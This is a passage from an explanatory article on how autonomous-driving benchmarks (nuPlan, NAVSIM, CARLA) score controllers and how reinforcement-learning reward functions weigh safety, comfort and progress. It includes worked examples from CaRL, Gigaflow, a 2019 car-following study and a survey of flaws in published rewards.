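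The score is zero if the car is at fault in a collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, leaves the drivable area, or drives more than 6 m into oncoming traffic. Hitting a single object, such as a traffic cone, halves the score. The "moving" term is zero if the car makes too little progress. *Asynchronous Large Language Model Enhanced Planner for Autonomous Driving* (2024) gives the threshold as 20 per cent of the human driver's progress in the same scene.

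Among the averaged terms, progress and speed-limit compliance can take any value from 0 to 1. Time to collision (TTC) and comfort can only be 0 or 1, and a single violation at any moment sets that term to 0.

Suppose two cars drive through the same scene. A cautious car covers 60 per cent of the distance the human driver covered and does nothing wrong. A faster car covers the full distance, but its time to collision (TTC) briefly falls below the limit as it approaches a braking car.

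| Term | Weight | Cautious drive | Faster drive with a near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Progress | 5 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Speed limit | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Comfort | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Score | | 0.875 | 0.688 |

The cautious drive scores higher because of the weight on TTC. The faster drive loses five of the 16 points for its near miss, while the cautious one loses two for covering only 60 per cent of the distance. The faster drive would score higher only if TTC had a weight below 2. A car that covered just over 20 per cent of the distance would still beat the faster drive, with a score of 0.75, but slightly below 20 per cent its score would drop to zero.

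The TTC limit matters as much as the weight. If the faster car had stayed just above the limit, it would have scored a perfect 1.0. Once the car has violated the limit, more near misses in the same scene don't lower its score further. Following closely at equal speeds doesn't lower the score either, because TTC is then infinite.

A collision that reduces a scene's score to zero also has a limited effect on the final result, which is an average over many scenes. Suppose the faster controller scores 1.0 whenever it doesn't crash and the cautious one always scores 0.875. The faster one has the higher average as long as it crashes in fewer than 12.5 per cent of scenes. Since nuPlan scenes last 15 seconds, that threshold is equivalent to one crash every two minutes of driving.

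Karnchanachari and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics reward conservative driving. In traffic that reacts to the car, a simple planner based on the Intelligent Driver Model scored 0.76, while UrbanDriver, which learned by imitation, scored 0.67. UrbanDriver was much better at predicting the human driver's path, scoring 0.90 on a separate measure against the simple planner's 0.30. The researchers note that the simple planner may have had an unfair advantage, because the surrounding cars used the same model.

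*nuPlan-R* (2025), a version of nuPlan with more realistic traffic, adds two measures that show these trade-offs more clearly. The success rate is the share of scenes with a score above zero, and the all-core pass rate is the share in which every core measure exceeds 0.5. Both drives in the example count as successes, but only the cautious one exceeds 0.5 on every core measure.

### The NAVSIM score

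NAVSIM tests controllers that plan from sensor data such as camera images. The controller proposes a path for the next four seconds, and a simple simulation moves the car along it. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) gives the scoring formula for the original version, which multiplies the collision and drivable-area terms by a weighted average of progress (weight 5), time to collision (5) and comfort (2).

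Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, introduced the current version, NAVSIM v2. Its score, called EPDMS, is

$$\text{collision} \times \text{road} \times \text{direction} \times \text{lights} \times \frac{5\,\text{TTC} + 5\,\text{progress} + 2\,\text{lane} + 2\,\text{HC} + 2\,\text{EC}}{16}$$

"Lights" means obeying traffic lights, and "lane" means lane keeping. According to *ActWorld-JEPA* (2026), history comfort (HC) takes the car's earlier motion into account, while extended comfort (EC) measures whether successive plans are consistent. Comfort's share of the averaged part has risen from a sixth to a quarter. A violation doesn't count if the human driver committed the same one in that scene, for example by crossing into the opposite lane to pass an obstacle.

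NAVSIM and nuPlan measure progress against different reference points. *MORE* (2026) explains that NAVSIM compares the car's progress with a safe upper bound estimated by PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner. If the two drives in the example made 60 and 100 per cent of that progress, they would again score 0.875 and 0.688. But NAVSIM does not multiply the score by a term for whether the car moves, so a car that stood still and satisfied every other term would score 0.688, the same as the faster car with its near miss.

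NAVSIM v2 runs this test in two stages to see whether a controller can recover from its own errors. It first scores a plan made from a real recording. It then scores further plans made from artificial images, which show the scene from positions the car might have reached four seconds later. The final score multiplies the two stages:

$$s = s_1 \sum_i w_i\, s_{2,i}, \qquad w_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{d_i^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

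where $d_i$ is the distance between an artificial starting position and the place where the car's first plan ended. With the standard setting of $\sigma^2 = 0.1$ m², a position half a metre away has 29 per cent of the weight of an exact match, and one a metre away has less than 1 per cent.

Multiplying the two stage scores makes the result look low, since 0.75 in both gives only 0.56. The two-stage score still agrees fairly well with full simulation. Across 83 planners, its correlation with nuPlan's closed-loop score was 0.89, compared with 0.83 for a single-stage score. Cao and colleagues had to leave out traffic lights, lane keeping and extended comfort because nuPlan's simulation does not support them, so the result doesn't validate those terms. It also compares two simulated scores with similar formulas, so it is not evidence about crashes on real roads.

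Published NAVSIM results are easy to misread. *DriveFuture* (2026) distinguishes scores calculated before and after a correction to the human-driver exemption. Readers also cannot reconstruct a total from published averages, because NAVSIM multiplies the terms scene by scene. *CodeWAM* (2026) notes that the same is true of the two-stage score.

### Combining ordinary driving with hazards

All three benchmarks calculate a score for each drive and then average. Noguchi and Yamamoto instead multiply results from two separate sets of scenes, the 137 ordinary scenes and 20 hazard scenes described earlier:

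$$\text{SRC} = RC_{\text{ordinary}} \times (1 - CR_{\text{hazard}}), \qquad \text{JSR} = (1 - CR_{\text{ordinary}}) \times (1 - CR_{\text{hazard}})$$

$RC$ is route completion and $CR$ is the collision rate. Safety-Weighted Route Completion (SRC) is high only if a controller makes progress in ordinary traffic and avoids collisions when something goes wrong. The Joint Safety Rate (JSR) is the chance that a controller gets through one ordinary scene and one hazard scene without a collision, if outcomes are independent.

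The reinforcement learning controllers were trained only on stored simulator drives. "Noisy" drives came from VAD, an imitation controller, with random errors added to its planned path. The results below are percentages.

| Controller | Route completion, ordinary | Collisions, ordinary | Collisions, hazard | SRC | JSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, imitation | 57.4 | 61.3 | 83.0 | 9.8 | 6.6 |
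| VADv2, imitation | 34.1 | 73.0 | 65.9 | 11.6 | 9.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, also copying the stored drives | 16.0 | 69.3 | 17.9 | 13.1 | 25.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, noisy drives | 52.8 | 51.1 | 29.9 | 37.0 | 34.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, noisy and random drives | 72.0 | 35.8 | 74.7 | 18.2 | 16.3 |

The controller trained on noisy drives has the best SRC and JSR, although the one that also learned from random drives completes more of its routes and has fewer collisions in ordinary traffic. Noguchi and Yamamoto found the same pattern across other training mixtures, where controllers that completed more of their ordinary routes tended to collide more often in hazard scenes. They suspect that random driving makes going straight look good by comparison, even when the car should stop.

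Both combined measures give hazards far more weight than their frequency on real roads warrants. JSR gives equal weight to hazard scenes and ordinary ones, but the controller that also learned from random drives would score higher if hazards made up less than about a quarter of drives. Another weakness of SRC is that an ordinary collision lowers it only by cutting the route short.

### CaRL: a reward close to the score

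A benchmark formula can also serve as a training reward. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, trained a controller with PPO on a reward modelled on the CARLA driving score:

$$r_t = \Delta R_t \prod_k p_{k,t} - T$$

$\Delta R_t$ is the percentage of the route completed during the time step, so a whole route is worth at most 100 points. Each factor $p_{k,t}$ is 1 unless the car breaks a soft rule. Driving in the oncoming lane reduces it to 0, a TTC violation to 0.5, and discomfort to between 0.5 and 1. Speeding and straying from the lane centre reduce it gradually. A collision, a red-light violation or leaving the road ends the drive, and the controller also loses $T = 1$ point for a collision or a red-light violation.

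The TTC penalty lasts for 500 steps, or 50 seconds. At CaRL's average test speed of 16 km/h, the car covers about 230 m in that time, so on a one-kilometre training route a near miss removes about 11 of the 100 points.

CaRL receives a top-down map with the exact positions of other road users, not camera images. Its network is small, with 2 million parameters. It trained on 300 million steps in CARLA, equivalent to almost a year of driving, in one week on a server with eight graphics cards. Jaeger and colleagues tested it on longest6 v2, a set of 36 CARLA routes of one to two kilometres with staged hazards:

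| Controller | Method | Driving score | Route completion (%) | Vehicle collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | Hand-written rules | 73 | 100 | 0.18 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 64 | 82 | 0.36 |
| PlanT | Imitation of PDM-Lite | 62 | 96 | 0.43 |
| Roach | Reinforcement learning | 22 | 77 | 2.42 |
| Think2Drive | Reinforcement learning | 7 | 39 | 2.55 |

These April 2025 scores use the older CARLA formula and are not comparable with scores from version 2.1. PDM-Lite averages 12.5 km/h, slower than CaRL, and receives advance information about which hazard is coming. Even CaRL, the best of the learned controllers, collides with another vehicle about once every 2.8 km, though the routes are full of staged hazards and CARLA also counts being hit from behind.

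Jaeger and colleagues argue against the more common approach of adding up many hand-made terms. Roach's reward, for example, gives points for matching the speed, position and direction that a set of rules prescribes, so it rewards mediocre driving if the rules are mediocre. Such rewards also have loopholes. Early in training, Roach sometimes learned to wait at green lights, because once the light turned red it could get the full reward for standing still.

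The main experiment varied the mini-batch size, the number of samples used in each network update. Raising it from 256 to 1,024 cut the driving score with Roach's reward from 34 to 2 but increased the score with the simple reward from 21 to 38. Large batches matter because they let many simulators run in parallel.

This is good evidence against Roach's reward, but weaker evidence against rewards with many terms in general. Roach's reward worked better with small batches, and CaRL's own reward also has five soft penalties and six events that end a drive, with sizes chosen by hand. The more important difference is probably that CaRL's penalties multiply progress, so a stationary car gets no reward. Under an additive reward, it can still collect points for being safe, legal and comfortable.

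### Is it good to train on the test score?

Jaeger and colleagues trained two versions of CaRL on nuPlan. The standard version, trained for 500 million steps, scored 91.3 when the surrounding cars replayed recordings and 90.6 when they reacted. The second version trained for twice as many steps, and its reward added progress, time to collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort in nuPlan's own 5:5:4:2 ratio. It scored 93.9 and 93.1, becoming the first purely learned controller to beat PDM-Closed in both kinds of traffic. Gigaflow, a controller trained by self-play, did slightly better in reactive traffic with 93.8, the highest reactive score in their April 2025 paper. Its reward had many terms with randomly varied weights, but it needed a trillion training samples.

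The results with replayed traffic show where the second version's improvement came from:

| nuPlan measure | Standard CaRL | Trained on nuPlan's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 91.25 | 93.87 |
| No at-fault collisions | 97.36 | 97.23 |
| TTC | 92.04 | 93.47 |
| Progress | 94.44 | 96.14 |
| Speed limit | 98.74 | 98.41 |
| Comfort | 89.09 | 97.14 |

The overall score rose by 2.6 points, but the collision result hardly changed. The largest change was in comfort.

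Training on the score is useful to the extent that the score measures what people want. It avoids the mismatch in which a controller gets a high return in training but does badly in the test. But this training doesn't reward anything the score omits, so a high score is weaker evidence of good driving in general.

A reward can also work on one benchmark and fail on another. In preliminary CARLA experiments, a reward using nuPlan's weights made driving worse because the controller got stuck standing still, which earns full marks for speed, comfort and TTC. This was less of a problem on nuPlan, because the car starts each scene at the human driver's speed and replayed traffic may hit it if it stops. Jaeger and colleagues therefore do not recommend that reward for general use.

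Even a small difference between the training reward and the benchmark score can affect safety. On nuPlan, a car can finish its route before the 15 seconds are up, and under CaRL's original reward, crashing after that point carried no further penalty. CaRL reports that controllers drove aggressively to make quick progress and did less to avoid collisions. Adding a bonus for every step without a crash fixed this. The bonus accounts for 60 of the 100 available points.

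In CARLA, the opposite is true of comfort, which is included in the reward but not in the score. Jaeger and colleagues added a comfort penalty, but had no human data to calibrate it for CARLA's simulated cars. They allowed braking of up to 20 m/s² and jerk of up to 30 m/s³, and warn that the result might not be comfortable in a real car.

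## How are safety, comfort and efficiency written into one reward?

CaRL's penalties multiply the progress a car makes, but most designers add. They give each aim its own term, choose a weight for it, and sum the results at every time step:

$$r = w_1 f_{\text{safety}} + w_2 f_{\text{efficiency}} + w_3 f_{\text{comfort}}$$

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes this weighted sum as the typical form, and warns that too many terms make the weights harder to tune and can send the controller conflicting signals. A designer can easily raise the comfort weight to seek a gentler ride, but it is much harder to predict how a given weight will affect the driving.

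### The problem of scale

Only the ratios between the weights in a reward matter, because multiplying every weight by ten leaves the best policy unchanged. Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 100 points. If the car earns 1 point for each second of progress, the penalty cancels the reward from 100 seconds of driving. If it earns 10 points at each of ten steps a second, the same penalty cancels the reward from only one second.

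Designers usually set collision penalties by hand, and *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) found little agreement about the reward terms themselves. The simplest safety term subtracts a fixed amount for any collision, so a slow bump is penalised as much as hitting a pedestrian at speed. One alternative makes the penalty proportional to $v^2 + 0.5$, where $v$ is the car's speed at impact. Others also penalise near misses, often using time to collision (TTC). For efficiency, many designers reward speed or distance travelled, so a car can earn reward for driving away from its destination. Nine of the publications in the review had no comfort term.

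A very high collision penalty can teach a controller to stay parked, because a parked car hardly ever crashes. Jaeger and colleagues kept CaRL's collision penalty small so that, early in training, the controller would not earn less reward by starting to drive than by staying parked. If the penalty is too low, a controller may earn more reward by hitting an obstacle than by waiting behind it. Knox and colleagues' sanity checks test for this fault.

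Designers can also infer a reward from recordings of good driving, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. But *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) notes that the method needs a lot of high-quality data, generalises poorly and produces rewards that are hard to explain.

### A car-following reward from 2019

The 2019 car-following controller by Zhu and colleagues is now a historical example, but its reward is still useful to study because it covers safety, efficiency and comfort in a formula short enough to check by hand:

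$$r = F_{\text{TTC}} + F_{\text{headway}} - F_{\text{jerk}}$$

$$F_{\text{TTC}} = \begin{cases}\ln(\text{TTC}/7) & \text{if } 0 \le \text{TTC} \le 7 \text{ s}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$$F_{\text{headway}} = \frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma h} \;\;\text{with}\;\; z = \frac{\ln h - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad F_{\text{jerk}} = \frac{j^2}{3600}$$

Here $h$ is the time headway in seconds, $j$ is the jerk in m/s³, $\mu$ = 0.4226 and $\sigma$ = 0.4365. All three weights are 1.

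The safety term is zero when time to collision (TTC) is 7 seconds or more. It drops to −0.34 at 5 seconds and −1.25 at 2 seconds, and falls without limit as TTC approaches zero.

The efficiency term scores headway with a lognormal density, a lopsided bell curve that Zhu and colleagues fitted to the headways of human drivers on one Californian freeway. The reward is highest at the curve's peak, 1.26 seconds, so the term partly trains the controller to imitate how closely those drivers most often followed.

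The comfort term divides squared jerk by 3,600, its largest possible value, to keep the result between 0 and 1. The simulated car can go from braking at 3 m/s² to accelerating at 3 m/s² within a tenth of a second, a jerk of 60 m/s³.

The recordings cover 45 minutes of afternoon traffic on a 500-metre stretch of Interstate 80 in April 2005. Zhu and colleagues used DDPG to train the controller on 938 of their 1,341 stretches of car-following, and kept the other 403 for testing. They compared its driving with that of the people in the recordings:

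| Measure | Controller | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Stretches with a minimum TTC under 5 s | 8% | 35% |
| Headways | 1 to 2 s | 0 to 6 s |
| Jerk | −5 to 5 m/s³ | −10 to 10 m/s³ |

The controller looks better on safety, comfort and efficiency at once. But the reward contains these same three quantities, so the results are only weak evidence that it describes good driving.

### Checking the formula by hand

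Suppose the car follows its leader steadily at the same speed. TTC is infinite, so the safety term is zero, and so is the jerk term. The reward then depends only on headway:

| Headway (s) | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.49 |
| 1.0 | 0.57 |
| 1.3 | 0.66 |
| 1.8 | 0.47 |
| 2.0 | 0.38 |
| 3.0 | 0.09 |

The reward is much higher at a headway of 1.3 seconds than at the 2 seconds that American driver training programmes recommend. Germany recommends 1.8 seconds, and drivers there risk a fine below 0.9 seconds, yet the reward is slightly higher at 0.9 seconds than at 1.8.

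The car can also move closer without being penalized. If headway is the gap divided by speed, a car at 20 m/s has to close the gap by 14 m to cut its headway from 2.0 to 1.3 seconds. As long as it closes at less than 3.7 m/s, TTC stays above 7 seconds and the safety term stays at zero.

This controller cannot brake harder than 3 m/s², so a gap of 1.3 seconds can be dangerous even though a computer reacts faster than a person. Suppose both cars are doing 20 m/s when the leader brakes at 6 m/s², and the controller responds one step later. The leader stops after 33 m, while the following car needs about 69 m. With a two-second gap of 40 m, the following car stops with almost 5 m to spare. With a 1.3-second gap of 26 m, it hits the leader at about 7.5 m/s, or 27 km/h.

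The controller probably got little training in responding to a lead car that brakes much harder than the 3 m/s² limit. Zhu and colleagues took that limit from the range of accelerations among the following cars in their recordings, and the lead cars on the same congested road are unlikely to have braked much harder.

The safety term also does not account for how severe a collision would be. At a TTC of 3 seconds, the car loses 0.85 points per step whether it is closing at 2 m/s or at 20 m/s.

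The comfort term has a different problem: its penalties are tiny compared with the rewards for headway. A jerk of 3 m/s³ subtracts 9/3,600, or 0.0025 points, while shortening the headway from 2.0 seconds to 1.3 adds 0.28 points at every step, 112 times as much. Equal weights therefore do not make the aims equally important. Because the term divides jerk by its largest possible value, all ordinary driving receives almost no penalty. Even 10 m/s³, the extreme of the human recordings, lowers the reward by only 0.028 points. After training, the controller earned about 0.64 points per step, nearly all of it from headway.

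Yet the ride was smoother than the human drivers', probably because even a tiny comfort penalty can decide between two ways of driving that are otherwise equally good. Once the car has settled at the headway that earns the most reward, abrupt changes would not earn it any more. A low comfort weight is also useful in an emergency, when the controller should brake hard. Designers who want a firmer guarantee of comfort can replace the penalty with fixed limits on acceleration and jerk.

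### What the test left out

Zhu and colleagues selected only stretches of recorded driving in which the same two cars stayed in one lane, so no car cut in between them. The lead car replayed its recorded motion, and the controller knew the gap and speeds exactly. There was no traffic behind the controlled car, so the test could not show whether shorter headways let the road carry more cars, although that was the reason for rewarding them. Designers who care about fuel choose a different efficiency term.

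In a 2020 journal version, Zhu and colleagues lowered the TTC limit from 7 to 4 seconds. They had tried limits from 1 to 9 seconds and found the choice made little difference. This fits the calculation above, in which the safety term has no effect during steady following. The new controller's average headway was 1.24 seconds, compared with 1.61 for the human drivers, and its average jerk was 0.63 m/s³, compared with their 1.73. It had larger TTC values than the human drivers even though it followed more closely on average.

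Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge in the 2020 version that a controller trained this way may still cause collisions after training has converged. They therefore added a rule that brakes at 3 m/s² whenever the gap falls below a calculated safe distance. There were 447 collisions in 3,000 training episodes without the rule and none with it. The 447 collisions do not show how often the finished controller would crash, because training includes random actions and the early stages of learning.

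The study also compared the learned controller with a conventional one that plans one second ahead by solving an optimisation problem at each step. With a target headway of 1.2 seconds, the conventional controller averaged a headway of 1.23 seconds and a jerk of 0.70 m/s³, both close to the learned controller's results. Much of the difference from human driving may therefore come from the chosen objective rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The learned controller's clearest advantage was computing time, at 0.05 seconds per stretch against 13 seconds.

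### Gigaflow: many cars and many sets of weights

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, used a weighted sum on a far larger scale. Their system, Gigaflow, trains one policy to drive every car in simulated towns, along with cyclists and pedestrians. The main parts of its reward are:

| Event | Reward | Weight $\alpha$ in training | Weight for cautious driving |
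|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the destination | $+1$ | none | none |
| Collision at speed $v$ (in m/s) | $-(\alpha + 0.1v)$ | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Leaving the road | $-\alpha$ | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Crossing a stop line at a red light | $-\alpha$ | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Exceeding a comfort limit, per step | $-\alpha$ | 0 to 0.1 | 0.05 |

The comfort limits are 3 m/s² for acceleration and 5 m/s³ for jerk. A car that exceeds both the forward and the sideways acceleration limit is penalised twice. Smaller terms encourage the car to keep moving, stay near the lane centre and face the right way.

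Gigaflow's reward has no term for TTC or headway, so the policy must learn a suitable following distance from its collisions. This requires giving weight to rewards far in the future. With a discount factor of 0.999 and steps of 0.3 seconds, a reward five minutes away has a weight of 0.37, compared with ten seconds away for the 2019 controller.

With the cautious weights, the comfort penalty is too small to make crashing score better than braking hard. Stopping from 20 m/s at 5 m/s², the hardest braking the simulator allows, takes four seconds, or about 13 steps. At 0.05 points per step, plus one penalty for the initial jerk, the car loses about 0.7 points by stopping, compared with 4 points for a collision at 10 m/s.

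Cusumano-Towner and colleagues draw new weights at random for each simulated road user at the start of each episode, instead of looking for a single best set. The network receives each road user's weights as inputs and learns a different driving style for each combination. A car with a collision weight of zero loses only 1 point for a crash at 10 m/s, the same amount it earns for reaching one waypoint, so it is freer to take risks. The network does not receive other cars' weights or destinations, and must learn to drive among both cautious and reckless cars. After training, the researchers can choose a style by setting the inputs, without retraining the network.

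They also made some of the traffic erratic. Up to 5 per cent of road users occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent sometimes brake sharply for no reason.

Some problems were easier to solve by changing the simulation than the reward. Because distant rewards count for less, a controller facing a long red light may earn more by driving through it. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues limited red lights to ten seconds in training, so that cars with a high penalty for running red lights would never earn more by doing so. They report that the policy still waited at longer red lights in later tests.

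### Three million kilometres between incidents

A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes less than ten days on one server with eight graphics processors. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that after training, the cars drove an average of more than 3 million km before colliding or leaving the road, or 17.5 years of continuous driving at about 20 km/h.

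Conditions in this test were favourable. All 50 cars in each simulated world used the same policy with the cautious weights. The researchers removed the random disturbances to the cars' motion, let the policy make 15 decisions a second instead of about three, and made each car perceive itself as 10 cm larger on each side. They note that American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, but human drivers face other people's mistakes and hazards that this simulation does not contain.

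The same policy did worse in scenes based on real recordings. In Waymax, a simulator that uses Waymo's public recordings, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined all of them and judged that only five were both the policy's fault and avoidable. They blamed most of the others on the simulator's rule-based cars or on scenes that began with vehicles already touching. But each scene covers less than 100 m, so even five collisions amount to one in less than 900 km. The scenes include merges and difficult turns, so this is not an estimate for ordinary driving either. The large gap between the two figures suggests that the 3 million km figure depends heavily on every car driving in a compatible way.

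### How much do the weights change the driving?

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained similar controllers on a detailed map of Tartu in Estonia, where they hope to use one in a real car. A waypoint is worth 0.25 points in their reward, and a collision costs

$$C\,(1 + 0.1v)$$

where $C$ varies at random between 0 and 1. In this version the weight multiplies the speed part as well, so for a car with $C$ near zero a crash costs almost nothing at any speed. At $C$ = 1, a crash at 10 m/s costs 2 points. This is half as many points as for a cautious Gigaflow car, but it is worth eight waypoints instead of four.

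The random weights produced different driving. Late in training, 49 per cent of collisions involved at least one car with $C$ below 0.1. Such cars should appear in 19 per cent of random pairs, so pairs that included one collided about four times as often as other pairs. The penalty may not explain the whole difference, because a collision ended a car's run only if its $C$ was at least 0.5.

Cars with a very low penalty weight for leaving the road left it more often, but above 0.25 a higher weight made no visible difference. Sisask and colleagues suggest that a car gains little by hitting the edge of the road, so a modest penalty is enough.

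Their controllers drove much worse than Gigaflow. On one set of CARLA routes, their better-scoring controller had a driving score of 30, against 93 for Gigaflow. Their networks were about a tenth of the size and had much less training, none of it on CARLA's maps. But some failures came from the reward. The controllers often drove past stop signs when no other car was near, because the reward gave them no incentive to stop.

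The reward penalised a car for crossing a line painted across its own lane while the light was red, so a car could avoid the penalty by driving around the line in the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations and found that the car had done this in about 16 per cent of them. Raising the red-light weight would not have helped, because a car that went around the line never received the penalty. The researchers propose an additional penalty for driving through the intersection while the light is red.

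## How much crash risk do published rewards accept?

Sisask and colleagues had to inspect finished drives to discover that their cars were driving around the stop line. Designers can find some faults in a reward without training a controller. They imagine a few drives, add up the reward each would earn, and check whether better drives get higher returns. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) did this for published driving rewards in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*.

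The study, first released in 2021, covers 19 publications from 2017 to 2020 and examines 10 of them in depth. The researchers calculated which driving each reward favours, but did not measure how often any car crashed.

### Eight checks

| Check | Question for the designer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Does the reward pay for a way of driving instead of an outcome? | 13 of 19 do |
| Preference ordering | Does the better of two drives earn more? | 7 of 9 fail |
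| Indifference point | How much crash risk makes driving no better than staying parked? | Too much in all 9 |
| Loopholes | Has the controller learned bad behaviour that pays? | One mild case |
| Missing attributes | Does the reward leave out an outcome that matters? | All 10 do |
| Redundant attributes | Does it count one outcome twice? | No count given |
| Trial and error | Did the designers adjust the reward until the controller drove well? | All 8 who described their process did |
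| Incomplete description | Could a reader reconstruct the training problem? | Not for 9 of 10 |

Knox and colleagues treat a failure on any of the first five checks as a flaw and a failure on any of the last three as a warning. Redundancy, for example, can be hard to avoid. A reward with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs counts damage to the car twice, but each penalty also covers something the other does not.

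Designing a reward by trial and error fits it to one algorithm and one length of training. The final training run is often longer than the trial runs, so it has more time to expose faults in the reward that the designers never saw. Comparing algorithms is also unfair if the designers tuned the reward for one of them.

The classic loophole is a car that drives in circles, collecting a reward for progress on every lap. Knox and colleagues found nothing so obvious, perhaps because designers who work by trial and error notice such behaviour and change the reward. For subtler cases, they suggest comparing the return of a drive that includes the unwanted behaviour with the return of the same drive, changed as little as possible to remove that behaviour. The controllers that waited at green lights under Roach's reward would fail this test. Jaeger and colleagues report that many of them eventually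 stopped waiting but still approached green lights more slowly than usual, presumably so that the lights would turn red before they arrived.

### Paying for a way of driving

Reward shaping supplements the rewards for the outcomes people want with others that guide the controller towards good behaviour. It is tempting because a reward given only at the end of a drive provides little information for training. The danger is that this guidance, though usually right, is sometimes wrong.

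Penalties for leaving the lane centre can discourage a controller from reducing crash risk. A reward for CARLA by Toromanoff and colleagues (2020), one of the 10 that Knox and colleagues examined, subtracts 0.25 points per step when the car is one metre from its planned path. At ten steps a second, giving a cyclist an extra metre of room for four seconds loses 10 points, while the penalty for a collision is 1 point. A collision also ends the drive and forfeits later rewards, so the controller would still usually score lower by hitting the cyclist, but it gives up a substantial number of points to reduce the risk.

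Penalties for changing lanes have a similar effect, because they discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian or an erratic driver. The effect depends on the size of the penalty. In a motorway reward by Huegle and colleagues (2019), a lane change subtracts 0.01 points and each two-second step earns up to 1 point, so the penalty would rarely change the car's decision.

Some forms of shaping come with a guarantee that they leave the best policies unchanged. The best-known method assigns a score $\Phi$ to every state $s$ and adds

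$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward at each step, where $s'$ is the next state and $\Phi$ is zero once the drive has ended. Suppose $\Phi$ is minus the distance from the lane centre and there is no discounting. A car that moves out by a metre to pass a cyclist loses one point, but regains it on moving back. An ordinary lane-centre penalty would charge it for every step in between. Of the 10 publications that Knox and colleagues examined in depth, eight used shaping, and none of the eight discussed such a guarantee.

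Reward shaping remains common. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) describes two otherwise identical controllers, one whose reward covers only collisions, leaving the road and reaching the goal, and one that adds terms for comfort, speed, direction and lane position. Sisask and colleagues also reward driving near the lane centre, but the amounts are small. Even at the highest weight, a car would need to drive a metre off centre for about 100 steps to lose what it earns by reaching one waypoint.

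Fuel use and collisions both matter, so a reward that includes both will sometimes trade one for the other, which is not always a fault. But Knox and colleagues argue that a correctly weighted fuel term should have almost no effect on how often a car crashes, because avoiding a collision is worth so much more than the fuel. The next two checks test whether published rewards come anywhere near the correct weights.

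### A crash halfway or a parked car?

The ordering check compares two outcomes. In one, the car drives perfectly until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would choose staying parked over a guaranteed crash, so the parked car should have the higher return.

Knox and colleagues could calculate both returns for nine of the 10 rewards. (In the remaining task, collisions appeared to be impossible.) They assumed that the car incurred no needless penalties before the crash, and did not discount later rewards. The numbers below are comparable only within a row, since each reward has its own scale:

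| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Completed drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving, 2017 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| City driving, 2018 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Racing game, 2018 | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Roundabout, 2019 | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Motorway, 2019 | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| City driving, 2020 | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| City driving with a motion planner, 2020 | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Junction, 2018 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
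| Driving among pedestrians, 2019 | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

In the first seven rows, the crash has the higher return. One of the seven is a racing game, where nobody expects real-world caution. The other six are meant for ordinary driving.

Most of these rewards fail because the car earns points continuously but loses points for a crash only once. The 2017 reward, which came with the original CARLA simulator, gives 1 point for each metre of progress. It subtracts about 2 points for a crash that pushes the car entirely into another lane, so the car can make up the loss by driving two metres. The motorway reward subtracts 10 points for a collision, but the car earns 1 point per step at top speed. At 30 steps a second, as Knox and colleagues assume, the penalty cancels a third of a second of driving at top speed.

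Rewarding partial progress makes the problem worse. Knox and colleagues compare a taxi service that always drops its passengers off halfway with one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both make the same average progress, but most people would much rather use the second. A reward proportional to distance gives both services the same average score, and a car that crashes halfway still gets half the reward for a full trip, even though that half may have been of no use to anyone.

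### From points to kilometres per crash

Two rewards pass the ordering check, which shows only that they rank a guaranteed crash below staying parked. Real driving carries a small risk of a crash, and the next check finds how large that risk can be before staying parked has the higher expected return.

Let $p$ be the share of drives that the car completes, and suppose that all the others end in a crash halfway. Driving and staying parked have the same expected return when

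$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

Solving for $p$ gives the indifference point:

$$p = \frac{G_{\text{parked}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{crash}}}$$

A controller that completes a larger share of its drives than this earns more by driving, and one that completes a smaller share earns more by staying parked. To convert $p$ into a distance, note that there are $p/(1-p)$ completed drives for every crash, and that the drive with the crash covers half the route. With a route of length $L$, the distance per crash is therefore

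$$d = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{2}\right)L$$

Suppose a completed drive of 1 km earns 100 points, a drive that crashes halfway earns −50, and a parked car earns 0. Then $p = 50/150 = 1/3$, which means two crashes for every completed drive. For each crash, the car covers 0.5 km in completed drives and 0.5 km before crashing, so $d$ is 1 km. A controller that crashed every 1.1 km would earn more under this reward by driving than by staying parked.

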